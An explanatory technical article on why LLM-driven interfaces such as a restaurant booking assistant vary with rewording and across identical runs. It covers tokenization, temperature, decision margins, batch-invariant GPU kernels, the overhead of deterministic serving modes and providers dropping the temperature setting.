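# Prompt sensitivity and non-determinism in interfaces driven by large language models

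## How a typed request becomes a structured output, and where variation enters

A large language model is a program that continues text. It produces its output one small piece at a time, based on patterns learned from a very large body of writing about which pieces tend to follow others. Many software products now place such a model between the user and an ordinary program. The user types a request in everyday language, the model converts it into a filled-in form, a database query or an instruction, and the program acts on the result.

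Interfaces of this sort are less predictable than a menu or a web form, and two properties account for much of the difference. *Non-determinism* means that exactly the same request, with the same model and the same settings, gives different outputs on different runs. *Prompt sensitivity* means that the output changes when someone rewords the request, or misspells a word in it, without changing what it means. (A prompt is the text that a model receives.)

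Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 somebody types "book a table for two next Friday at seven" into a restaurant's booking assistant. The assistant may book Friday 11 December or Friday 18 December, since English allows both readings. In *See you next Tuesday*, a student thesis at Lund University, Wohlin (2019) asked people to interpret "next" with a weekday at various distances and found the phrase most ambiguous when the day was three or four days ahead, as Friday is here. The meaning also varies by region. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Schedulers stumble over what ‘next’ week means*, speakers in southern England tend to take "next Sunday" as the nearest one, while speakers in Scotland, Northern Ireland and much of the United States would more likely mean the Sunday after.

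### What the booking software needs

Booking software cannot act on a sentence. It needs a *structured output*, meaning output in a form that a program can read. Here the form is JSON, a common text format that pairs field names with values:

```
{"name": "book_table",
 "arguments": {"date": "2026-12-11", "time": "19:00", "guests": 2}}
```

This structured output is a *tool call*, which names a function and its arguments so that software can run the function. The developer lists the available functions in advance and writes a *schema* for each, a formal description of the fields, their types and their allowed values. The schema for `book_table` might require a date, a time and a whole number of guests.

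OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the request together with the list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs its own code with the arguments in that call, then sends the result back, and the model writes a final reply or makes a further call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a similar arrangement, in which the model only emits a structured request and other code carries it out. That code usually has no access to the sentence the person typed, so if the date field holds 18 December, it reserves a table for 18 December.

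An *agent*, as the software developer Simon Willison defines it, is a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. It chooses tool calls and reads their results until the task is done. A *reasoning model* writes intermediate reasoning before its answer, and OpenAI sells several whose reasoning the user never sees.

### From typed text to scores

Before a model processes a request, a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, each a word or part of one, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. That list has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, according to *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run.

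How a word is split into tokens depends on its spelling, so a typo that a human reader would hardly notice can substantially change the model's input. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token, while the misspelling "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, shows the same effect with "doctro" for "doctor", and finds that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to handle typos worse than those that use smaller pieces.

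Tokenizers also split dates in odd places. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) give the example of "20250312", which a tokenizer may split into "202", "503" and "12", so that no piece matches the year or the month. They link heavy splitting to accuracy losses of up to 10 points on unusual dates, historical or far in the future. This probably matters little for a dinner in December 2026. Larger models reassemble the pieces well, and *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found only a weak link between splitting and accuracy in English, German and Chinese.

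The application sends the model the typed sentence along with instructions, tool definitions, perhaps some earlier conversation and, ideally, today's date. Together these form one long sequence of tokens, the *context*. Variation can first enter here, and it is easy to miss because the context can change while the visible request stays the same. For example, the context differs if the same sentence is typed on another day, or after the assistant has stored a note about last month's booking. Comparing two such runs does not test the model's repeatability, because the model received different inputs.

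From the context the model computes one raw score for every token in its list. Such a score is a *logit*. In the notation of Hydari and Iqbal, the model condenses the whole context into a vector $h$, and the logit of candidate token $i$ is

$$z_i = w_i^{\top} h + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers the model learned for that token in training. A candidate scores high when its vector $w_i$ lines up with $h$. There is no dice roll in this calculation. Given the same context and identical arithmetic, it yields the same logits every time.

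### From scores to a date

Suppose the model has to settle the day and has only three possible continuations: 11 December with a logit of 2.0, 18 December with 1.9, and a question back to the user ("Do you mean the 11th or the 18th?") with 0. This is a simplification, because a real model that asks a question would usually do so at the start of its reply, before opening a JSON object, and a date may take several tokens. Hydari and Iqbal make the same simplification when they treat a whole function name as one token. The argument still holds, since runs diverge at the first token that differs.

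The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. At $T = 1$ the three exponentials are about 7.39, 6.69 and 1, which add up to about 15.07. Dividing each by that sum gives the middle row of this table.

| Temperature | 11 December | 18 December | Question to the user |
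|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

Next the software has to choose. If it *samples*, it draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1, which determines the choice. At temperature 1, a number below 0.49 gives 11 December, one from 0.49 to about 0.93 gives 18 December, and anything higher gives the question. If the software draws 0.62, it books the 18th. On the next run it draws a new number and may well book the 11th. Sampling is still repeatable in principle, because a pseudo-random generator produces the same draws when it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal supply code in which two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, sample identical text this way.

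Developers often lower the temperature to get steadier output, but the table shows that this can have little effect. Two independent runs of this request disagree about 56% of the time at temperature 1 and about 50% of the time at 0.5. The lower setting mostly removes the question to the user, which falls from 7% to 1% and is arguably the best of the three outcomes for this request. The disagreement persists because the two dates' logits are so close. The ratio between their probabilities is $\exp(0.1/T)$, so the temperature has to drop to about 0.02 before the probability of 18 December falls to 1%.

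At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so software treats the setting as a special case and always takes the token with the highest logit, a method called *greedy decoding*. It involves no random draw, so here it gives 11 December on every run as long as the logits don't change.

### The margin

These scores can change. The *margin* is the gap in score between the best candidate and the second-best, in this case 0.1. Suppose a disturbance, which might be a rounding difference in the provider's hardware or a typo, lowers the logit of 11 December by 0.06 and raises that of 18 December by 0.06. The scores are now 1.94 and 1.96, so greedy decoding selects 18 December. Raising both scores equally would not change the choice, because the second-best candidate has to gain more than the margin relative to the best. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves that, in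 general, greedy decoding cannot change its choice while the margin is greater than the range of the disturbance, which is the largest change to any logit minus the smallest.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement. It compares the texts that models produce with greedy decoding in two 16-bit number formats that round differently. With TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, the two formats produced different outputs on 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. Where the outputs first differed, the median margin between the two leading tokens was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the tokens were exactly tied. In matched cases where the outputs agreed, the median margin was about 5.9. The margin distinguished the two groups, whereas the rounding error that built up inside the model was much the same in both.

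A gap of 0.1 logits is low for a typical token but about right for one that flips. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the usual gap in mathematics and code at 1 to 3 logits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports a median gap of 0.125 for greedy choices that changed when a server processed other requests alongside. Close calls are also unevenly spread. In the reasoning text examined in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), most tokens were close to certain, and a minority were "forks" where the text could go several ways. The booking request should look similar. Once the model has started the tool call, the braces, the field names and the year are hardly in doubt, and most of the risk is in the day.

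A changed token affects the tokens after it because the model appends each chosen token to the context and computes the next logits from the longer context. Once the model has chosen "18", for example, the confirmation message will mention the 18th. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) states the general hypothesis that replacing a single token with a probable alternative can significantly change everything after it. In the TinyLlama experiment, 24 of the 59 diverging pairs differed in length, one of them by 236 tokens.

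With a reasoning model, runs may diverge long before the JSON. If the hidden reasoning contains the words "next Friday, so the 11th", the margin at the date field will probably be wide, and a developer who inspects only that field will miss that the two dates were nearly tied a few hundred tokens earlier. With an agent, the effects continue outside the model. If the restaurant is full on the 18th, the run that chose that date gets back "no tables" and tries eight o'clock or another restaurant, while the run that chose the 11th has already finished.

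### Three kinds of variation

A customer who gets the 11th on one day and the 18th on another will call the assistant inconsistent. The cause could be non-determinism, prompt sensitivity or ambiguity, and each needs a different fix.

Non-determinism occurs when a customer types the same sentence twice in the same context and gets different outputs. The cause is random sampling or numerical variation in the model's computation. One can measure it by sending the identical request many times.

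Prompt sensitivity is variation in output caused by rewording a request without changing its meaning. If the customer types "book a table for two next Friday at seven" the first time and "reserve a table for 2 next Friday at 7" the second, the tokens differ, so the logits differ. This happens even when the model is perfectly repeatable, and the effect can be much larger than the variation between identical calls. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) measured both in models that score the progress of a task from images of it under way. Ten identical calls for each of 300 cases gave an average standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. The ratio may not carry over to systems that book tables, but the result suggests that repeating one request a few times is not enough to establish that a system is stable.

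Ambiguity is a property of the request, so making the output repeatable does not resolve it. "Next Friday" has more than one correct reading, and greedy decoding with perfect arithmetic would book the 11th for every customer, including those who meant the 18th. Antidote's *There's Always Next Week* (2020) concludes that the safest course is to state the calendar date. An assistant can do this for the customer by replying "Friday 11 December, at seven?" before it books.

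The three are hard to tell apart from outputs alone. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that when repeated samples disagree, the cause may be an unreliable model or a request with several valid readings, and sampling cannot show which. Their detector makes small mechanical edits to a question, such as swapping in a synonym, expanding a contraction or putting "Hey so" in front, and then checks whether the answers vary. On average, it modestly outperformed the alternatives. It averaged between 0.61 and 0.64 with models of 3 to 27 billion parameters, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of ambiguous from clear questions. Asking the model directly whether the question was ambiguous averaged between 0.49 and 0.58.

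That detector uses the same kind of edits as a test of prompt sensitivity would. If the answer changes, one researcher may record a defect in the model and another may record evidence that the question was ambiguous. Both can be right, since an ambiguous request plausibly produces small margins, and small edits can flip them. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that, in code generation, ambiguous requirements increased variation both between outputs of the same model and between models. A fair test of prompt sensitivity therefore needs requests with only one right reading, so a request for "next Friday" made on a Monday is a poor choice.

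A consistent answer does not prove that a request was clear. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the readings a question has in the world from those a particular model can produce, and the second set is often smaller. If a request could mean either the 11th or the 18th, a model that gives the 18th no probability will book the 11th every time.

### When a different word is a different action

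Most variation in a chat reply is harmless. "The 11th is free at seven" and "Yes, there's a table at seven on the 11th" differ in nearly every token but give the customer the same information. Programs can also differ in their text and often still behave the same. When Du and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write short programs in the two number formats, only 26.2% of the programs matched token for token, but 97.6% of the pairs got the same test results. Variation mattered more in mathematics, where the same model's final answer switched between right and wrong on 19% of the problems.

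A structured output leaves much less room for harmless variation, because it is short and nearly every value in it has an effect. Changing one digit can move a date from the 11th to the 18th, and an extra digit can turn a refund of 20 dollars into one of 200. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent that writes `lookup_order` on one run and `escalate_case` on another, and a database query that asks for customers whose status is "active" on one run and "active" or "pending" on the next. These are small edits to the text, but the second query returns a different list of customers.

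A chat reply can also mention both Fridays and leave the choice to the reader, but a date field holds only one date. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that two readings of a database request may need differently shaped tables, so no single query can serve both. The model has to ask the user or choose a reading, and the user may not notice that it chose. In a test called *ToolSandbox* (2024), a user wanted a reminder to buy chocolate milk at a particular branch of a grocery chain. The search returned several branches, and GPT-4o, a model since superseded, attached the reminder to the first one without asking. In the same test, the older GPT-4 had to work out "next Friday 5PM" and moved the current time forward by 6 days and 16 hours. The result was wrong under any reading of "next Friday", but it was still a well-formed time. In the restaurant example, 11 December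 and 18 December both satisfy the schema, so the booking software accepts either one, and the customer may not find out which was booked until the evening itself.

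## One thousand identical requests at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the same request should produce the same answer every time. Horace He tested this in September 2025 for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

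All 1,000 answers are identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". They first differ at token 103, where 992 continue with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Later differences produce the rest of the 80 distinct answers.

Sampling cannot explain the differences, so the logits must have changed slightly between runs, even though the model and prompt stayed the same.

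### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer stores a fractional number with a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 3 and 3. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Each 3 then disappears in the same way, so the total is 1,000. Now suppose it adds the numbers in pairs. The first pair again gives 1,000, but the second gives 6, and 1,000 plus 6 is 1,006, which rounds to 1,010. The same four numbers have two different totals, depending on how the computer groups them. (The exact answer is 1,010, but adding in pairs is not always the more accurate method.)

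In a more extreme case, Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results.

Three digits is close to real practice. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three decimal digits of precision. FP16, another 16-bit format, is somewhat more precise, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven digits. Each logit is the result of many additions, so adding in a different order can shift it slightly. As the TinyLlama experiment showed, a shift of this size changes the output only where the margin is tiny.

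### How other people's requests change the order

Providers rarely run one request at a time, because a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores and works more efficiently when several requests go through the model together as a *batch*. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured 845 tokens per second with ten requests in progress and 931 with eleven, so the eleventh request barely slowed the others.

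The programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, called *kernels*, divide the work according to its size. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. When the batch is small, that would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial results. In the example above, one core gets 1,000, while two cores sharing the sum get 1,010.

This is enough to explain the Feynman result. A request may share its batch with two others at a quiet moment and with forty at a busy one. Batch size determines how the kernels split their sums, which determines the rounding and so shifts the logits. Where the shift is larger than the margin between the top two tokens, greedy decoding picks a different token. The other requests affect the answer only through their number, not their text, and the user neither knows nor controls that number.

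Software that avoids this has *batch invariance*: a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it.

The order in which GPU threads finish does not normally explain the differing outputs, though many accounts say it does. A GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel, and they finish in an unpredictable order. Some kernels add up the results in that order, using an instruction called an atomic add, which guarantees that every core's number goes into the total but not when. But the kernels that compute a language model's output do not normally need atomic adds. Thinking Machines Lab checked this by multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and the results were identical to the last bit.

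It then multiplied a single row by a matrix, once alone and once in a batch of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows are irrelevant, but the two results differed by as much as 1,669. (The matrices hold values up to 1,000 that largely cancel, which exaggerates the rounding error.) Rerunning the comparison on the same hardware and software gives the same difference, so it isn't random. The server as a whole is deterministic in that the same set of requests gives the same set of answers. It looks random to each user because they see only their own request.

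The thread explanation has nonetheless persisted. Thinking Machines Lab quotes an example of it from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), and *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) still lists thread scheduling among the causes.

Later measurements support the batch explanation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each text through a model twice on its own and then once in a batch. The two solo runs always chose the same tokens, but batching changed some choices. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave the same statistics, presumably because the kernels summed in the same order for all three. For one small model, batching affected more than half of the steps when the text was 256 tokens long but none when it was 512. A developer who tested only at 512 tokens would conclude that the system was deterministic.

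Flips of this kind are rare per token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier work that found a rate of 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five models. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would contain several flips, while a 40-token tool call would usually contain none. A reasoning model that writes at length before its tool call has many more chances to diverge, as does an agent that makes a series of calls.

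### Making the sums independent of the batch

One remedy is to compute every sum in the same order, whatever the batch size. Three operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers and so need this treatment.

*Normalisation* rescales the vector $x$ that represents a token, so that its values stay in a manageable range. The common version computes

$$y_i = \frac{g_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}},$$

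where $d$ is the length of the vector and the $g_i$ are numbers the model learned in training. The sum under the root is the sensitive part. A batch-invariant kernel always does the whole of it on one core, even if other cores stand idle. The loss is tolerable because small batches finish quickly anyway.

Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time. Each entry of the result is a sum of products. The batch-invariant kernel divides the result into tiles and has one core complete all the sums in a tile, with the same tile size and hardware instruction for every batch. Thinking Machines Lab's kernel was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues measured a larger loss with the same kernels on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. The standard library peaked at 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel at 194, which is 63%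 lower.

*Attention* is the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one, so its sums get longer as the text does. It is the hardest of the three to fix, partly because servers keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache, and some kernels sum the cached tokens and the new ones separately. If a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens need three blocks and 48 new ones need two, for a total of five. If all 128 tokens are new, they need only four. The grouping therefore depends on how much of the text the server has already processed. Putting the new tokens into the cache before the summing starts solves this.

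The other difficulty is that attention over a long text is too slow on a single core, so the kernel has to split the text. The usual kernels choose the number of pieces based on the load, but Thinking Machines Lab fixed the size of each piece. A text of 1,000 tokens is always split into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, however busy the server is.

With these kernels in place, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

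To measure how much determinism slows generation, Thinking Machines Lab ran a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds in the default mode and 55 seconds in the first deterministic version. An improved attention kernel cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds, which is 62% longer than the default and means 38% fewer answers per second.

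These two percentages are easy to mix up. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports a "throughput cost" of 61.5%, but a throughput loss of that size would have made the run take about 68 seconds. The same passage attributes the 1,000 identical answers to Qwen3-8B, which was used only for the timing.

### Different hardware and finer arithmetic

Batch-invariant kernels only remove variation caused by batch size. A model too large for one GPU runs on several, which have to combine their partial sums, and different types of GPU may round differently. To measure how much this matters, Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

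DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, was affected the most. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation is nearly three problems. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points, which suggests that AIME's small number of problems explains much of the spread. The two models without a reasoning phase varied by less than 2 points on AIME.

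Answer lengths varied even more. For a given AIME problem, the length of the reasoning model's answer had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens across the set-ups, compared with about 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason first. Yuan and colleagues' abstract presents the 9% and the 9,000 tokens as differences between set-ups, but they are standard deviations, so the gaps between the extremes are larger. The comparison between the two kinds of model is a little uneven, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. Still, the result fits the mechanism, since a flip early in the reasoning can lead the model to a different line of argument, which may take thousands of tokens more or fewer to finish. Customers who pay by the token would then be charged different amounts even if the final answer were the same.

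Higher-precision arithmetic makes the disturbance smaller but does not remove its cause. In FP32, the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME did not vary. On the 500-problem test, nearly every answer diverged at some point in BF16, compared with a few per cent in FP32. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest change they saw in a margin was 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These are the ratios expected from formats that store 7, 10 and 23 binary digits after the leading 1, since $2^{10-7} = 8$ and $2^{23-10} = 8{,}192$. Batching changed 320 of a small model's 32,640 token choices in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

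FP32 needs roughly twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts each to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

Rounding also matters when a model samples. Fu and colleagues measured how token probabilities shift when the batch changes. The shifts were largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and very small near 0 or 1. The softmax formula roughly predicts this, because a small change $\delta$ in one token's logit changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$ at temperature 1, and $p(1-p)$ shrinks towards zero at both ends. In the restaurant example, the two dates have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.44, so both are in the sensitive range. A shift of 0.01 hardly affects how often each date comes up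 over many runs, but a developer who has fixed the seed to repeat a run may find that the same random draw now selects the other date.

### Cheaper ways to repeat an answer

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in the batch, including those that do not need a deterministic answer. Gond and colleagues show this with SGLang, another open-source serving program. Eleven ordinary requests ran at a combined 931 tokens per second. When one of them needed a deterministic answer, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and the combined speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

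The LLM-42 system uses a technique that others use to speed models up. The server first generates a group of tokens, say 32, with its ordinary fast kernels, then puts them through the model again in a batch whose shape never varies. Most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the shape is the same, so this second pass gives the same result on every run. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the second pass's choice at that point, discards the rest and continues from there. It also overwrites the cached intermediate results from the fast pass, which could otherwise carry a small difference forward. The server sends the user only tokens that have passed the check.

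The second pass is fast because a model can check many known tokens at once but has to generate new ones one at a time. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Longer stretches are more efficient to check, but a failed check wastes more work. The server had to recompute about 7% of tokens with stretches of 32 tokens and 46% with stretches of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second.

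The developer chooses determinism for each request, so an application could use it for tool calls and leave it off for chat. The check makes a token repeatable, but not more likely to be right.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead of the server. They added a penalty to the usual training objective, which applies whenever the margin is too small:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\bigr).$$

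Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest logits, $m$ is the desired margin and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They set $m$ to twice the largest disturbance they normally saw, since rounding can lower the highest logit and raise the second-highest at the same time.

On school mathematics problems, the share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% after ordinary fine-tuning to 38.1% with the penalty. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips happened at the same margins as before, so the training made flips less frequent but could not rule them out. The benefit did not carry over to programming tasks, and all the trained models had fewer than 0.5 billion parameters. The penalty also pushes the model to commit to whichever token it already prefers, right or wrong. For a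 request like "next Friday", this could turn a near-tie between 11 and 18 December into a confident choice and hide the ambiguity from anyone who looks at the scores.

Most people who need determinism use the modes built into serving programs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's mode within weeks of the Feynman experiment and reported an overhead of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes an equivalent mode that runs on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel hardware. It warns that the mode may be slower and that a gap remains for certain unusual model sizes when a model runs across several GPUs.

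The slowdown can be much greater than those early figures. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested both modes in November 2026 with two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on four GPUs. In deterministic mode, SGLang took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token as in its default mode, and vLLM took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The highest values come from runs where requests arrived faster than the server could handle them, so the queue kept growing. At loads each system could sustain, the deterministic modes still took about twice as long as Detent in the reported cases.

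Detent recovers most of the lost speed. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant individually, but outputs can vary when the serving program switches between kernels as the batch size changes. Detent finds the few values that control this switching and holds them constant. Its median time per token was 1.01 to 1.22 times the default. The constants have to suit the traffic. In the worst case, lengthy documents took more than four times as long with settings chosen for short chats as with settings chosen for those documents.

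Two other systems control the batch instead of changing the kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches with filler so that the model always processes the same shapes. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch's shape, and adds only 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time in tests with batches of four. The table puts the measurements on one scale, but they come from different models and loads, so only large differences are meaningful.

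| Method | Test | Time relative to default mode |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels from Thinking Machines Lab in vLLM | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers | 1.62 |
| SGLang's mode, measured by Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, bulk processing | 1.32–1.56 |
| SGLang's mode, measured by Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 12 requests per second | 2.16 |
| SGLang's mode, measured by Xin and colleagues | Two larger models, several loads | 1.59–6.34 |
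| vLLM's mode, measured by Xin and colleagues | Two larger models, several loads | 2.83–10.3 |
| Detent, measured by Xin and colleagues | Two larger models, several loads | 1.01–1.22 |
| Fixed batch shape in *BlockLock* | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, batches of four | 1.05–1.07 |

Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with LLM-42, which they adapted to a newer version of SGLang. With live traffic, LLM-42 was 15% to 20% slower than Detent when only 2% of requests had to be deterministic, and about four to five times slower when all of them did. In bulk processing of long documents, LLM-42 was slightly faster as long as no more than a fifth of requests had to be deterministic. Xin and colleagues developed Detent and were testing a rival system, but they checked that their adapted version of LLM-42 performed like the original.

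None of these methods guarantees the same answer everywhere. Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, with the same model, hardware and settings, so a provider that moves a request to a different type of GPU may get a different answer. All of these methods also require control of the server, so a developer who rents a model over the internet depends on what the provider offers. Some providers no longer let customers set even the temperature.

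### Whether determinism is desirable

Average scores may not show how determinism helps an ordinary user. Xin and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 1,319 school mathematics problems under light, medium and heavy load, in SGLang's default mode. The text of the answer changed on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. Accuracy still stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, because some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. In a booking system, similar changes could give a customer the wrong booking and leave a developer unable to reproduce the customer's complaint.

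Identical results also matter in model training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and a training program adjusts the model based on the rewards they earn. The training program recomputes the probability of every token, and if its kernels round differently from those on the server that generated the answers, it is in effect learning from a slightly different model. In one such run at Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through. Making the two programs match bit for bit prevented the collapse, as did a standard statistical correction for the mismatch.

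In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that enforced determinism does more harm than good. They say a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single fixed answer per prompt conceals this. They expect enforced determinism to reward memorised benchmark answers, hide abilities that appear only when a model tries several lines of reasoning, and cause safety tests to miss rare but dangerous outputs.

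To support the first claim, they gave 17 models four language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reworded the questions with paraphrases, small edits and rewrites meant to confuse, and divided the average accuracy on the reworded questions by the accuracy on the originals. Each model answered each question once with greedy decoding, then by majority vote over ten answers at temperature 0.7. For Anthropic's Claude, the ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with majority voting. Nearly all the other models showed the same pattern.

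This comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of answers, because it sets one greedy answer against ten sampled ones. A majority vote tends to beat a single answer, since occasional mistakes get outvoted. Testing whether sampling itself helps would require comparing one greedy answer with one sampled answer, or giving both methods ten attempts. Greedy decoding could produce ten answers to vote on by answering ten rewordings of the question, for example.

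Batch invariance does not require greedy decoding. According to vLLM's documentation, its example, which uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed, produces the same output in any batch. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers at temperature 1 and reproduced every one exactly in different batches. Fixing the seed, as in Hydari and Iqbal's GPT-2 example, does not change the model's probabilities, so someone who wants ten varied answers can use ten seeds and reproduce the same answers later.

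The software does not always achieve this. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes the mode as compatible with sampling, but Xin and colleagues found that its seeded answers changed whenever one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling method. This is a flaw in one implementation, and Detent avoids it by not mixing methods.

Variation from batching is also a poor guide to a model's uncertainty. In the restaurant example the margin is 0.1, so if rounding moves the logits by only 0.01, greedy decoding will still choose the 11th every time. Sampling would quickly produce the second reading too. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and most of their objections apply to the habit of taking one greedy answer, which removing the noise does not require.

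Their advice on testing is stronger. A single greedy run doesn't show that the 18th was almost as likely as the 11th, and a harmful output that appears once in a hundred samples may not appear in a greedy run. Repeatability can also help an attacker, since a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards once will do so again. Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging, checking that an update hasn't broken anything, and reinforcement learning. Gond and colleagues, who build a deterministic system, also want determinism only for requests that need it. The two groups mainly disagree about the default.

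There is a fairly good case for making a booking assistant deterministic if the overhead is closer to 10% than to 100%. When a customer complains about a wrong date, the developer can replay the request, see the same tool call and look for the cause. Determinism is less useful for creative writing.

Even perfect determinism guarantees the same output only when requests are identical token for token. Claude's greedy ratio of about 0.8 means it lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the questions were reworded, and batch-invariant kernels would not have prevented the loss. A fully deterministic assistant could book 11 December all 1,000 times someone types "book a table for two next Friday at seven", but 18 December all 1,000 times someone types "reserve a table for 2 next Friday at 7".

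## Model providers withdraw the temperature setting

For years, the standard advice to developers who wanted steady output from a model was to set the temperature to zero. As of December 2026, the newest Claude models reject that setting and recent Gemini models ignore it. OpenAI had already fixed the temperature of its reasoning models at 1.

### What the settings did

A developer's program sends requests to a hosted model through an API, and each request can include settings as well as text. In an older API reference, Anthropic gave temperature a range of 0 to 1 and a default of 1, and recommended low values for analysis and high ones for creative writing. It also warned that results would not be fully deterministic even at 0.

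Two related settings remove unlikely tokens before the random draw. *Top-k* keeps the k candidates with the highest scores. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of leading candidates whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the restaurant example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the two dates (0.49 and 0.44) and drops the question to the user. The software then rescales the dates' probabilities to 0.52 and 0.48. Any top-p below 0.49 keeps only the 11th, which at this step amounts to greedy decoding.

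OpenAI also let developers send a *seed* with each request to fix the random draws. Each response included a *system fingerprint*, a code identifying the configuration of OpenAI's servers. If the code differed between two requests, OpenAI had changed the configuration, which might explain a different output.

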